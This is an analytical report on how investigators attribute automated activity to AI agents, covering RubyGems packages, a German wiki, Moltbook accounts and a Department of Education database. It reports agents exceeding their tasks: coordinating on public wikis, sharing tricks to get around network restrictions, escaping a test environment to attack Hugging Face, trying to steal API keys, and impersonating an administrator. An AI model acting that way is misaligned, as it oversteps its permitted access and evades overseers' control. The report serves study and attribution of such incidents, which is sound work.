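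The study's main weakness, as Li acknowledges, is that it has no set of accounts whose true status is known. Researchers could measure how often the method is wrong by testing it on a few hundred agents they had left alone and a few hundred they had prompted by hand. Li compared posting rhythm with the content of the posts and with the profiles of the accounts' owners, and found no significant association with either. Li suggests this may be because they measure different kinds of human influence, but it means that neither supports the classification. Li collected the data, analysed it with AI tools and wrote the paper in under three weeks, and warns that errors may remain.

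The method can also be wrong about how much a person influenced an agent's posts. If someone tells an agent to post now but lets it choose the subject and write every word, the agent looks human-influenced. If someone else writes a religion into an agent's settings and lets it promote that religion on schedule, the agent looks autonomous, even though this person had more influence on what appeared on the forum.

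Four Moltbook accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all comments in the initial observation period. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps date from a single day, 5 February. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concludes that one person was running all four accounts with a script. But the comments were more varied than those of a typical account, and Li allows that there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

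The four accounts show why regular timing cannot serve as a general test of autonomy. In Li's main analysis, regular spacing over hours suggests an agent that nobody is prompting, but for these accounts, tight spacing over seconds suggests a script run by a person. The first interpretation depends on OpenClaw's schedule. Agents working through assigned tasks, like those on the German wiki, have no such schedule, so uneven timing does not suggest that a person is prompting them.

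### RubyGems: from spam campaign to agents

In May 2026, a flood of strange packages forced RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby, to stop accepting new users for four days. Investigators at the time knew the uploads were automated and described them as spam, an attack on the registry or data theft.

The security company Mend flagged more than 120 packages on 11 May. Its *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes an attacker who then created thousands of accounts and uploaded tens of thousands of packages. Some contacted British government websites, and Mend took the consistency of those targets as evidence that "someone planned this." Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, the nonprofit behind RubyGems, called the episode a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups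 due to malicious attack*.

Another security company, Socket, examined more than 150 of the packages and named the campaign GemStuffer. It found scripts that copied pages from UK local council websites and published them on RubyGems as new packages. Socket concluded that the packages were designed to move data out, not to infect large numbers of developers, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). It was unclear why anyone would do this to collect council calendars and agendas that were already public.

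On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the activity to agents that OpenAI was running internally. It credits Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the independent researcher who had extended the wiki search, with first noticing the likely connection. Its timeline begins with one package on 5 May, includes more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, and ends with 83 on 18 June. The timeline includes far fewer packages than Mend's total, so the attribution may not cover the whole flood.

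The council documents make more sense if an agent was answering a research question. Xakep's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, says the packages from May contained meeting calendars and documents from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. In June the target was a data file from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A criminal group could hardly sell any of this. A scraper's author might want the council records, but would have little reason to store them in a public software registry instead of on their own computer.

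The other evidence rules out fewer explanations. Kitts and colleagues ran some packages through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, and it rated them 100% AI-generated. This mainly shows that a model wrote the code, though they treat it as evidence of an agent swarm. A criminal or a scraper's author could have asked a chatbot for the code and then run it as an ordinary script.

Hundreds of package names contain "oai", and 15 packages list it as their author. A person posing as an OpenAI agent could have left those letters, but a hoaxer usually wants to be noticed, and nobody publicly explained the clue for four months. A hoaxer in May would also have had to choose the same sort of files as the agents on the German wiki, before most of those agents' activity had happened.

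Package names can also wrongly suggest adaptation. Five names on the published list end in ten-digit numbers that appear to be timestamps, all from the same 33 seconds early on 12 May. Each name refers to a different version-control program, which keeps successive versions of files. The names could come from an agent trying one idea after another, but a simple loop working through five options would have produced the same names at the same speed, and the agent may well have written that loop itself.

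Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki agents the most convincing part of the case, since OpenAI had already acknowledged those agents. The packages and the wiki share 49 files, and 1,397 packages mention a page-fetching service that the wiki agents used heavily. But Xakep associates the 49 files with the June packages. Kitts and colleagues, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, say that the May agents used the same methods but sought different files of a similar kind. The shared files are the most specific link, so the case for attributing the small June batch is stronger than the case for the May flood.

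Willison also quotes a comment in one package that describes the code as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark. An analyst in May could reasonably have read that as a confession, but a model might also have written it to describe how its code would look to a security team. Real attackers have good reason to leave out the word "malicious", although a model working for an attacker might include it.

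OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", apparently as part of a training run, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. The two statements are compatible because RubyGems can't tell from an account or an address whether a model chose to upload a package, while OpenAI can compare the packages with its own records.

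OpenAI's description of the tasks as benign also leaves out much of what worried people in May. Kitts and colleagues found attempts to steal users' API keys, the secret codes that let a program act on someone's behalf, though RubyGems says it found no evidence that any of them succeeded. An agent with a harmless goal can still try to steal something while pursuing it, so attempted theft is weak evidence that a criminal group was responsible.

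The packages hadn't changed between May and September, but investigators could now compare them with the German wiki, and OpenAI's admission had made an agent swarm a much more plausible suspect. Labels from before that comparison can persist in databases. Strobes' *MAL-2026-8174* (2026), a catalogue entry dated 7 July, lists one of the "oai" packages only as malware. A researcher counting AI incidents from such catalogues would miss this one.

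### The password vault

Mend found another odd set of packages in June, 14 in total, uploaded over six and a half hours. *RubyGems supply chain attack* reports that they contained a password vault stolen from a mock password manager filled with synthetic data. The vault had 63 items, including SSH keys, credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets. A browser extension had copied the contents, built the packages inside the browser and uploaded them. Mend says it cannot tell whether this was research or a rehearsal for a real theft.

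The technique resembles GemStuffer's, since in both cases someone used RubyGems to store data. Grouping packages by technique would put the vault in the same cluster, and OpenAI's agents would then appear to have stolen passwords. Grouping by content would separate the two, because the GemStuffer packages held public records. Neither method is reliable here, because several people or models could independently think of storing data in a registry, and one developer's agents can work on very different tasks. A mock password manager would suit a human researcher's demonstration as well as a security test for an AI agent.

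Mend doesn't name an author, and the details it has published don't show whether there is a connection with the May packages. The package names and the full upload key would be much better evidence than the technique. Mend has withheld them but offers them to verified security researchers, who could check, for example, whether the same key uploaded any of the packages that Kitts and colleagues attribute to OpenAI.

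### When people direct the agents

A case Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how hard it can be to rule out a person using an AI tool. The company said a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from reconnaissance to attack. They had also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

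A victim's log could contain most of the signs in the table, including high volume and a new approach after each failure, but not the operators' approvals. Most of the actions were autonomous, but people wanted the break-ins and decided how far they should go. Anthropic could see the operators' role because it had access to their instructions. At RubyGems, by contrast, the task was to retrieve public information, according to OpenAI.

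Outsiders had little evidence for checking Anthropic's account, and the estimate of 80 to 90% depends on records that only Anthropic holds. Security researchers including Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations could look for in their own logs. Some also doubted that the AI had been as independent as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic had said that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators still had to check its results. The company first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

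## What can timing show?

When two sets of traces both look like the work of agents, investigators often start by comparing dates. Li's test of posting rhythm looked at one account at a time. Attribution arguments from timing compare one activity with another, in four ways:

- Overlap: both activities were under way during the same period.
- A shared start or stop: both began or ended at nearly the same moment.
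- Order: one event came before another, so it could have caused it.
- Reaction time: one event followed another so quickly, or so regularly, that it looks like a response.

The table lists events on the wikis alongside events elsewhere. Most of the dates come from collusion.wiki, Cable and colleagues, and Willison, but the date of the 26 June visits comes from noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*.

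| Date in 2026 | On the German wiki and similar sites | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | | Agents' requests through urlquery.net start to number in the thousands |
| 5 May | | First package in the RubyGems timeline |
| 11 May | First attempts to edit public wikis | Two-day flood of packages begins at RubyGems |
| 24 May | First successful post on the German wiki | |
| 2 June | A moderator starts removing pages | |
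| 16 June | Edits jump to about 13,000 in a week | |
| 18 June | | Last batch of RubyGems packages |
| 20–21 June | | Agents probe an Australian health-statistics site through urlquery.net |
| 21 June | First visits from addresses tied to OpenAI staff | |
| 22 June | Edits stop | Agents' requests through urlquery.net collapse |
| 26 June | 33 of the staff addresses visit | |
| 27 June | | A security alert at OpenAI leads to a different group of agents |
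| 1–2 July | Last few edits | |
| 9–13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |

### Overlap and order

Overlap in time is weak evidence of a common source because long activities tend to overlap by chance. Suppose two unrelated activities each last 30 days and fall at random within the same 60 days (invented figures). They will share at least one day 99.8% of the time. Two activities from the same source could hardly overlap more often, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

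The wiki activity overlaps with the preparations for the Hugging Face attack, since Willison dates those agents' message board to around 8 May. OpenAI's models were behind both, but researchers think there were two swarms. One reason, according to Fortune, is that the wiki agents were allowed to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had escaped from a closed test environment. A large developer can run many jobs in the same month, so an investigator can't tell from the month alone which job a trace came from.

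The order of events is most useful for ruling causes out, because a cause can't come after its effect. It is much weaker evidence that an earlier event caused a later one. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service by agents the Foundation believes OpenAI was operating. It says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. The caution is sensible because a busy service can fail for many reasons. Hourly records could help by showing whether the service slowed as the agents' queries increased and recovered as they fell.

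The researchers found attempts to edit public wikis on 11 May and the first successful post on the German wiki on 24 May. This timing fits a swarm gradually learning where it could write, but the earlier attempts could also have come from a separate group of agents or from a person. Comparing the addresses and wording of those attempts with those of the later posts would help distinguish between these explanations.

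The activity may have begun before 11 May, the date of the earliest surviving trace, because some wikis don't save very short edits. collusion.wiki places the 11 May attempts on publictestwiki.com, while Willison places them in the practice area of another wiki. Both accounts could be right if the agents were trying several sites.

Willison also suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, so later agents could go there without searching for it. This could help explain the jump on 16 June, but so could a new batch of tasks. OpenAI's transcripts could distinguish between the two explanations by showing whether agents searched for the wiki first.

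### Why a shared stop says more

A shared stop is usually better evidence than an overlap because few things end two activities on the same day. It is also usually better evidence than a shared start, because agents that begin work together may take different amounts of time to find a site they can use, while a shutdown stops them all at once.

Suppose two unrelated activities each stop once in a 60-day window, with every day equally likely. The chance that they stop on the same day is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. If a common shutdown would always end both on the same day, a match is 60 times as likely under a common shutdown as under coincidence, which is a likelihood ratio of 60. If a common shutdown would do so only half the time, the ratio is 30.

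The match is worth much less if the analyst had to search for it. Suppose the analyst compares one activity with 20 others, all unrelated. The chance that at least one of them stops on the same day is

1 − (59/60)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.29

or about 29%. Someone who reports the one match and leaves out the 19 failures makes a fairly ordinary coincidence look like a rare one.

Both figures also assume that unrelated activities stop independently, but a common cause can make them stop at the same time. For example, 22 June 2026 was a Monday. Suppose that half of all jobs end on a Monday because staff deal with problems after the weekend, and that the window contains nine Mondays. If one job stops on a Monday, an unrelated job has a 0.5 ÷ 9 chance, or about 5.6%, of stopping on the same Monday. That is more than three times the original figure, although neither job affected the other.

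Some common causes are much stronger than the working week. An Azure outage could stop two companies' jobs in the same minute. The shared stop would be good evidence that both jobs depended on Azure, but it wouldn't show that the same company was running them.

A common cause can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If five activities stop together because their hosting company has failed, an analyst who treats the stops as independent will multiply the ratio of 60 by itself several times. The extra matches add very little evidence because a single failure caused all five stops.

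### The stop on 22 June

Agents edited the German wiki on 26 of the 30 days before they stopped, according to collusion.wiki. An ordinary lull is therefore an unlikely explanation for the silence from 23 to 30 June. If each day independently had a 4 in 30 chance of passing without an edit, the chance of eight silent days in a row would be about one in ten million. Quiet days probably come in groups, so the real chance is higher, but it is still small.

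Cable and colleagues say that the agents' use of urlquery "collapsed the same day the wiki activity did". The wiki's stop date had been public since 4 September, almost three weeks before they published, so they could test against a fixed date. Readers would still need to know how many other services they compared with the wiki.

The moderator's deletions are a poor explanation for the stop. They began on 2 June, and the agents became far more active afterwards. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Deleting wiki pages also wouldn't have stopped anyone from using urlquery. If the wiki had blocked new edits instead, its server log should contain failed attempts after 22 June.

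A change at urlquery could explain the fall in scans but not the end of the wiki edits, almost all of which came from Azure addresses. The agents may also have found a way to keep their scans private, in which case the public count would have fallen even if they were just as active. The attempt to register an account that Help Net Security reported came eight days before the collapse. Only urlquery's own records could rule out a switch to private scans, but that explanation would also make it a coincidence that the wiki edits stopped on the same day.

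A service can end an activity by itself. The RubyGems registry stopped accepting new accounts during the flood in May, so the end of the flood is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew or did.

Both stops could also have happened because the developer closed the agents' routes to the outside while letting them continue their tasks, or because the whole job ended. The wiki's visitor records could help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI's page-fetching tool kept reading the wiki at its usual rate after the edits stopped, the agents were probably still working but could no longer write. If the reading stopped too, the job had probably ended, though the developer could also have blocked the site.

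Neither explanation accounts for every trace. Agents made a few more edits to the German wiki on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, and the agent edits that Fortune reported on the chemistry-class wiki continued into July. Cable and colleagues found similar activity on urlquery as late as 16 September. So the event on 22 June seems to have ended most of the activity, but some agents either kept running after it or started later. The exact dates of the chemistry edits would help, because if the July ones were also made on the 1st and 2nd, they may belong to the same late burst as the German wiki edits.

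Transluce's list includes unattributed newspaper searches, so the later urlquery scans may not all be OpenAI's. But the total collapsed in a day, which would be surprising if several unrelated groups had each sent a large share of the traffic. This suggests that most of the earlier scans depended on one source, or at least on one thing that failed.

Researchers could learn more from the same records by comparing hours instead of days. In the illustrative calculation, two unrelated activities have a 1 in 1,440 chance of stopping in the same hour. If the last wiki edit and the last of the heavy urlquery traffic were many hours apart, a single shutdown would be less likely to explain both.

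### Did OpenAI shut the agents down?

The first visits from addresses that the researchers tie to OpenAI employees came on 21 June, a day before the edits stopped. collusion.wiki concludes that employees had discovered the activity and that the company probably intervened. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known about the wiki or when.

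If the stop was unrelated to the visits and equally likely on any of 60 days, it had a 2 in 60 chance, about 3.3%, of falling on the day of the first visit or the day after. Suppose OpenAI would shut down a job that quickly in 30% (an invented figure) of cases where staff discovered something like this. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.30 ÷ 0.033, or about 9. That is useful support for the researchers' explanation, but the ratio depends on a guess about how quickly OpenAI reacts.

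Limited evidence suggests that OpenAI's reactions vary a great deal. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the discovery to 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

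A scheduled end to the job is a serious rival explanation because it could account for both the visits and the stop. Staff reviewing results as the job neared its end might have found the wiki in the agents' transcripts and opened it. The 3.3% would then no longer apply, because the visits and the stop would have a common cause.

The busiest day for visits was 26 June, when 33 of the employee addresses visited the wiki, accounting for 30% of all the page views that the researchers attribute to employees. Those visits came four days after the edits stopped, so they could not have caused the edits to stop. They would fit either an investigation after an emergency shutdown or a discovery made after a routine end.

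The posts might help show whether there was an emergency shutdown, because the agents were working through timed rounds of questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then more than 43 minutes of "downtime" before a follow-up. If OpenAI had stopped launching new tasks and let the current ones finish, posts should have tailed off over an hour or more. An emergency shutdown would have cut off many agents in the middle of their rounds. A sudden end would not be conclusive, since a scheduled job can also have a hard deadline, but a gradual decline would count against an emergency shutdown.

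The Reuters report of 4 September, which Willison quotes, complicates the sequence. Its sources say that OpenAI officials learned of the incident "weeks ago", but the first visits were almost 11 weeks before the report. The sources may have meant June. If they meant August, either the June visitors didn't tell senior staff or they hadn't understood what they were seeing. OpenAI's record of who ordered the job to stop, and why, would resolve this directly.

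Reaction times are better evidence when they repeat many times. On the German wiki, OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually requested a page within several minutes after it was written from an Azure address. The tool averaged almost nine requests a minute in June, so a request to some page on the site would be expected within a few minutes of any edit. The timing is evidence of a link only because the tool requested the same page. To measure how strong that evidence is, researchers could compare how often the tool requested each page just after an edit with how often it did so at other times.

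One agent posted a trick for getting around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. This suggests that the second agent read the first one's post, mainly because it referred to a particular trick, though the short delay also helps. The exchange provides almost no evidence of which company was running the agents.

### How timestamps mislead

Most of these comparisons depend on dates, and a date depends on the time zone. Cable and colleagues count urlquery scans by UTC day (UTC is the international reference time). In June, San Francisco is seven hours behind UTC, and Germany and Austria are two hours ahead. A visit at 8 p.m. on 21 June in San Francisco is at 5 a.m. on 22 June in Germany. If the wiki's dates follow German time, a urlquery scan and a wiki stop with the same date could be up to 26 hours apart, and a scan and a stop in the same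 minute could have different dates.

One agent's post can help check the wiki's clock. On 19 June, the agent warned the others that a deletion sweep appeared to be under way "as of external 14:04 UTC". If the server stamped that post shortly after 16:04, the server is probably using German summer time.

"Stopped on 22 June" can also be ambiguous by a day, because it can mean that the last edit was on 22 June or that 22 June was the first day without one. Analysts who use different definitions for two activities can miss a real match or create a false one.

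An archive's timestamp records when the archive captured a page. In an ordinary archive copy, the text could have appeared months earlier, so the timestamp shows only that the text existed by then. The gap can be small for requests that agents made through an archive. Cable and colleagues published one such request to the US Department of Education, with a long number in its label. If the number is a count of seconds since the start of 1970, a common way for computers to store time, it represents 08:03:28.9 UTC on 17 June. The archive's timestamp is 08:03:45, about 16 seconds later.

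Precise timestamps may not be enough to reconstruct the order of one agent's actions. The department's website received more than two requests a second on average that day. If they were evenly spread, around 90 arrived during the 40 seconds before the failed hacking attempt. Consecutive requests could therefore come from different agents, and investigators have to use the requests' contents to decide which came from the same agent.

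Back-dating is easy when the author supplies the date. The dates in the wiki agents' names were apparently random, and a programmer can give the files in a software package almost any date. A wiki's server or a package registry normally records the time of an edit or upload itself, so the author can't choose it, though someone who controls the server may be able to change it later. A copy in an unconnected archive is a useful check because the site's owner can't alter it.

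Incident registries have to choose one date for events that lasted weeks. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* lists the German wiki incident under 24 May, the day of the first successful post. The agents' mass coordination began more than three weeks later, and the public learned of it in September. An analyst who compares dates from several registries could therefore find a delay or a match that reflects only how each registry chose its date.

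A gap in the records can look like a stop in activity, and an investigation can miss a real stop that falls outside the period it examines. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents from training, so it was not in a position to find out what happened on 22 June. The fact that its report doesn't mention the wiki is therefore very weak evidence that the incidents were unconnected.

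Analysts can also create a match by choosing the window after seeing the data. The last RubyGems packages appeared on 18 June, four days before the wiki edits stopped. An analyst who wanted to link them could count any gap of up to four days as simultaneous. Nine days out of 60 would then count as a match, which gives an unrelated activity about a 15% chance of matching and a set of 20 about a 96% chance of containing at least one match. The choice of start date can also create a match. The RubyGems flood and the first attempts to edit public wikis both date from 11 May, but they no longer match if the RubyGems activity is dated from its first package on 5 May. To avoid this, analysts can define a start, a stop and a match in writing before they look at the second activity, then report every comparison they make.

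## What can shared infrastructure and repeated identifiers show?

Timing can suggest that two activities are related, but it rarely identifies the company responsible. Investigators also compare the addresses that requests came from and look for repeated names, labels and passages of text. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviewed findings from six investigators or groups who had looked for more sites like the German wiki. Many had matched strings of data from the wiki to identical strings elsewhere, or had compared usernames. Others searched for the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa, and some traced posts to Microsoft Azure addresses. All those who spoke to Reuters had found more than ten sites, but their totals varied; one researcher counted 18 and Sydney Von Arx's group counted 23. These totals depend partly on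 what each investigator accepts as a link.

A good indicator is exclusive, meaning that few other sources would leave it innocently, and hard to plant. Both properties affect the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(indicator, if company X is the source) ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Here *s* is the chance that some other source would leave the indicator innocently, and *f* is the chance that one would plant it. Suppose that half of a company's agents put its name in their usernames, and that *s* is 1% and *f* is 4% (all figures here are invented). The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If only 20% of the company's activities leave an address from its own network, but *s* and *f* for the address total 0.1%, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200. The address is therefore much better evidence, even though it appears less often.

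The table ranks seven indicators, strongest first, by how much they usually help to show which company was responsible.

| Indicator | Who else might leave it innocently | What planting it would take | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in a range the developer owns | Guests on the company's network | Access to that network | Someone at the company was involved, perhaps only as a reader |
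| Fetch traffic from a named product, at addresses the developer publishes | Any user of the product | An account and a request to open the page | The developer's product read the page |
| Long identical string on two sites | Anyone who copied it or encoded the same file in the same way | Copy and paste | The traces share a source, or one copied the other |
| Identical obscure question | Anyone who has the question | A few searches on the same subject | A shared task |
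| Label inside a request | Anyone whose software uses the same letters | One line in a program | A common source, with a hint of the developer |
| Self-chosen name | Another company's model, or a person | Typing it | A hint of the developer |
| Address in a cloud provider's range | All the provider's customers | Renting a machine | Automation |

This order would change for a different question. If the owner only wants to know whether a program made an edit, a cloud address ranks near the top. Identical strings and questions don't identify a company. They link a new trace to an older one, so an attribution based on them is only as reliable as the attribution of the older trace.

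### The 98.5% from Azure

collusion.wiki calculates that 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits its researchers judged to be the agents' work on the German wiki, DseWiki, came from Azure addresses. About 255 came from elsewhere. The percentage is the best-known figure about the wiki, but it doesn't cover the 1,000 or so posts on other sites, or anyone who only read the pages. Press accounts mix up these totals. For example, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that all 18,000 messages were on DseWiki.

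If the researchers used Azure addresses to decide which edits the agents made, the 98.5% figure would partly be a result of that method. This would make little difference on a wiki with so few human edits.

The Azure addresses can't distinguish OpenAI from a customer who also rents machines there, but they help a little in comparing developers. According to collusion.wiki, OpenAI relies on Azure more than any other frontier AI company, though it also uses other providers. If 60% of OpenAI's agent jobs ran on Azure, compared with 10% of a rival's (invented figures), an Azure address would favour OpenAI over the rival by a factor of 6.

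The ratio stays at about 6 even after 17,000 edits, because whoever set up the job chose the provider once and that choice determined the addresses of all the later edits. An analyst who treated just ten edits as independent would multiply ten 6s together and get a ratio of about 60 million.

An exact IP address is more informative than a range. If two sites receive posts from the same Azure address in the same minute, one customer probably sent both. The same match a month apart is much weaker evidence, because cloud providers reassign released addresses to new customers.

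### Why an agent's name is not testimony

The agents on DseWiki used more than 3,700 names, and the researchers told Reuters that around half appeared to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Those names did not necessarily account for half of the edits, since agents may have used some names more often than others. The average was fewer than five edits per name.

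A language model produces a name such as "OpenAIResearcher" from its training and whatever text it has received for the task, which don't necessarily contain accurate information about who is running it. The name therefore differs from a witness's statement, which an investigator can test by asking how the witness knows and checking whether they were in a position to know.

The agents' names may not reliably show which company's model they ran on. Even the dates in the names were apparently random. "OpenAIJul3Watcher" contains a date one day after the last known agent edit on the wiki, and "OAIResearchMar26" contains one almost two months before the first. If the agents' instructions had described them as Google's researchers, they might have put that in their names instead. A model from another company might also call itself an OpenAI product, because developers train models on public text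 that includes a great deal of ChatGPT's writing.

The names are still evidence that the agents had some connection with OpenAI, through their instructions or training, and they link pages that share the same odd style. But about 1,850 names refer to OpenAI, and one habit of one model could have produced them all, so they don't count as 1,850 independent pieces of evidence.

The same caution applies to the names agents use when registering with official bodies. TechRadar describes an agent that set up a temporary email address and tried to register for a US Bureau of Economic Analysis data key as "OpenAI Research". A registration form makes the name look more official, but the agency would have had only a throwaway address to check it against. Another agent tried to get Census Bureau data with keys that other people had accidentally exposed. Investigators who trace such a key will find its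 owner, who may know nothing about the requests.

### ChatGPT's fetch tool and OpenAI's own addresses

When someone asks ChatGPT to open a web page, a tool called ChatGPT-User requests it. Any program can put "ChatGPT-User" in its user-agent string, but OpenAI publishes the addresses that the real tool uses, so a site owner can check whether a request is genuine. The 380,901 requests that collusion.wiki counted in June came from those addresses. Because the tool usually opened a page soon after an edit from Azure, the requests connect otherwise anonymous Azure machines with an OpenAI product.

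The connection is much better evidence of the developer than of the operator. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, says OpenAI's models power millions of other applications, which also fetch pages. A prankster could edit a wiki page from a rented Azure machine, ask ChatGPT to read the page, and leave the same two traces. Repeating this for thousands of pages would take a program, which would itself be using OpenAI's product.

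The DseWiki evidence most specific to OpenAI is a set of visits from 13 addresses in blocks that the public registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". Their browsing looked human, and collusion.wiki associates them with OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It attributes another 42 addresses to employees because their visits followed very similar patterns. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a registry entry, but some of the argument depends on it, since at least 20 of the 33 addresses attributed to employees that visited the wiki on 26 June must belong to the group of 42.

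Even a company's own address identifies only a network, not a person or a purpose. Global Voices (2014) examined a list, compiled by a Norwegian programmer, of 6,909 anonymous edits to the Russian Wikipedia from Russian government addresses. Although the addresses were not in doubt, the article concluded that readers could only guess whether the people responsible had acted independently. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, discussed a study that had picked out 86 editors in a search for Russian agents, and warned that no analysis of Wikipedia edits could prove an editor's identity to the standard of a criminal court.

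The OpenAI addresses on DseWiki belonged to readers, whose visits show that someone at the company was interested in an obscure wiki more than two months before the public heard of it. Staff would visit if the agents were OpenAI's own, but also if the company was investigating a customer's misuse of its models.

collusion.wiki therefore offers four further reasons for thinking that OpenAI itself was running the agents:

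- OpenAI rents out cloud machines through Codex, its coding product, but customers cannot start them in bulk with a program. An outside operator would have had to set up its own Azure machines.
- Running so many agents for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company.
- The agents tried to plant hostile code on the wiki and to impersonate an administrator. OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers would probably have blocked at least one of these.
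- The researchers could not find the agents' tasks in any public test.

The cost rules out hobbyists but not a well-funded company that builds or tests agents. The argument from safeguards holds only if they would have worked, and an outside tester might have had access without them. The missing tasks are harder to explain if the operator was an outsider, although an outside company could have written its own private tasks. Together, these points make OpenAI the more likely operator, but they all concern what an outsider would probably do. Ars Technica describes the link to OpenAI as an educated guess, which the company later confirmed.

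### What a copied string can prove

Some agents on DseWiki stored data for later use. For example, four pages, "OAIIPEDSMay16Map0" to "OAIIPEDSMay16Map3", held compressed parts of a US data set on colleges and universities. Compressed data looks like a long run of meaningless characters, so two sites are very unlikely to contain the same run by chance.

Unrelated sources can still produce a match in two ways. First, two agents could download the same public file and compress it with the same software, which can give identical results. The gzip format used on DseWiki has a timestamp field, and if the software fills it in, separate compressions will usually differ by a few characters, so an exact match that includes the timestamp points to copying. Second, anyone could copy the text from DseWiki, because its pages were public from the start. Such a match shows that the second writer, or someone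 they got the text from, had seen the first text, but establishing whether both writers belonged to the same operation requires other evidence.

Counting the sites where a string appears can also exaggerate the evidence. According to Reuters, one person, Helmut Leitner, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. An agent that had worked out how to post on one could probably post on the others, so all six cases may result from a single discovery.

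### The US Department of Education case

On 17 June 2026, the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt recorded more than 200,000 requests to the Civil Rights Data Collection, a US Department of Education database about schools. The requests were for statistics, specified by codes for a school year, a measure and a state. Cable and colleagues found that many of the codes fitted question dsqa_250 in DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of test questions for web-searching agents.

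The question is which of four states, Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia, had the most full-time-equivalent counsellors per student listed as a victim of racial bullying or harassment in the 2017–2018 school year. In the database, year code 9 means 2017–2018 and measure 130 means victims of race-based bullying. The agents' state codes, 11, 28, 41 and 46, match the positions of GA, NC, SC and VA in an alphabetical list of postal abbreviations that includes the District of Columbia.

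There are 249,900 ways to choose four places from a list of 51, but that number overstates how surprising the match is, because the four states are neighbours and a student comparing south-eastern states might choose them too. That student would also have to want the same year and the same measure of bullying. The published list of matching codes has no code for counsellors, the other half of the question. Requests for counsellor data in the same four states would make a coincidence very hard to believe.

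More than 10,000 of the requests, or about 5%, also had a tag that began with "oai" followed by a long number. Cable and colleagues report that 99.6% of the tagged requests "use a combination of the three query parameters" and conclude that the senders were trying to answer dsqa_250.

That wording has two possible meanings. The tagged requests may contain the particular codes that fit the question, or they may contain a year, a measure and a state with any codes. The researchers' example of a tagged request has year code 10, measure code 1 and state code 1, none of which is on their list of matching codes. On the stricter reading, this example must be one of only about 40 exceptions. On the looser reading, the 99.6% shows little more than that the tagged requests used the database in the ordinary way. Agents often tried codes to find out what they meant, so a request with the wrong codes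 could still have been a step towards the answer. The researchers have released the requests, so anyone can count how many tagged ones contain the matching codes.

The tag is good evidence that the requests containing it are related, since few unrelated programs would add the same letters in the same place, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was involved. "OAI" also stands for the Open Archives Initiative, whose identifiers begin with "oai:" and are common in library catalogues. An investigator should rule out a link to the initiative because these requests came through a web archive. The initiative's identifiers also contain a collection name and a second colon, whereas the tag in the published example has only digits after the letters. OpenAI is the more natural reading, but any programmer could have typed those letters.

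The match with dsqa_250 is most useful for understanding the task. A full answer needs only eight numbers, two measures for each of the four states, so more than 200,000 requests suggest that many agents were attempting the same question or that some were badly stuck. The match also makes it unlikely that anyone meant to attack the database. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents were being graded on finding information and had not been given a hacking task.

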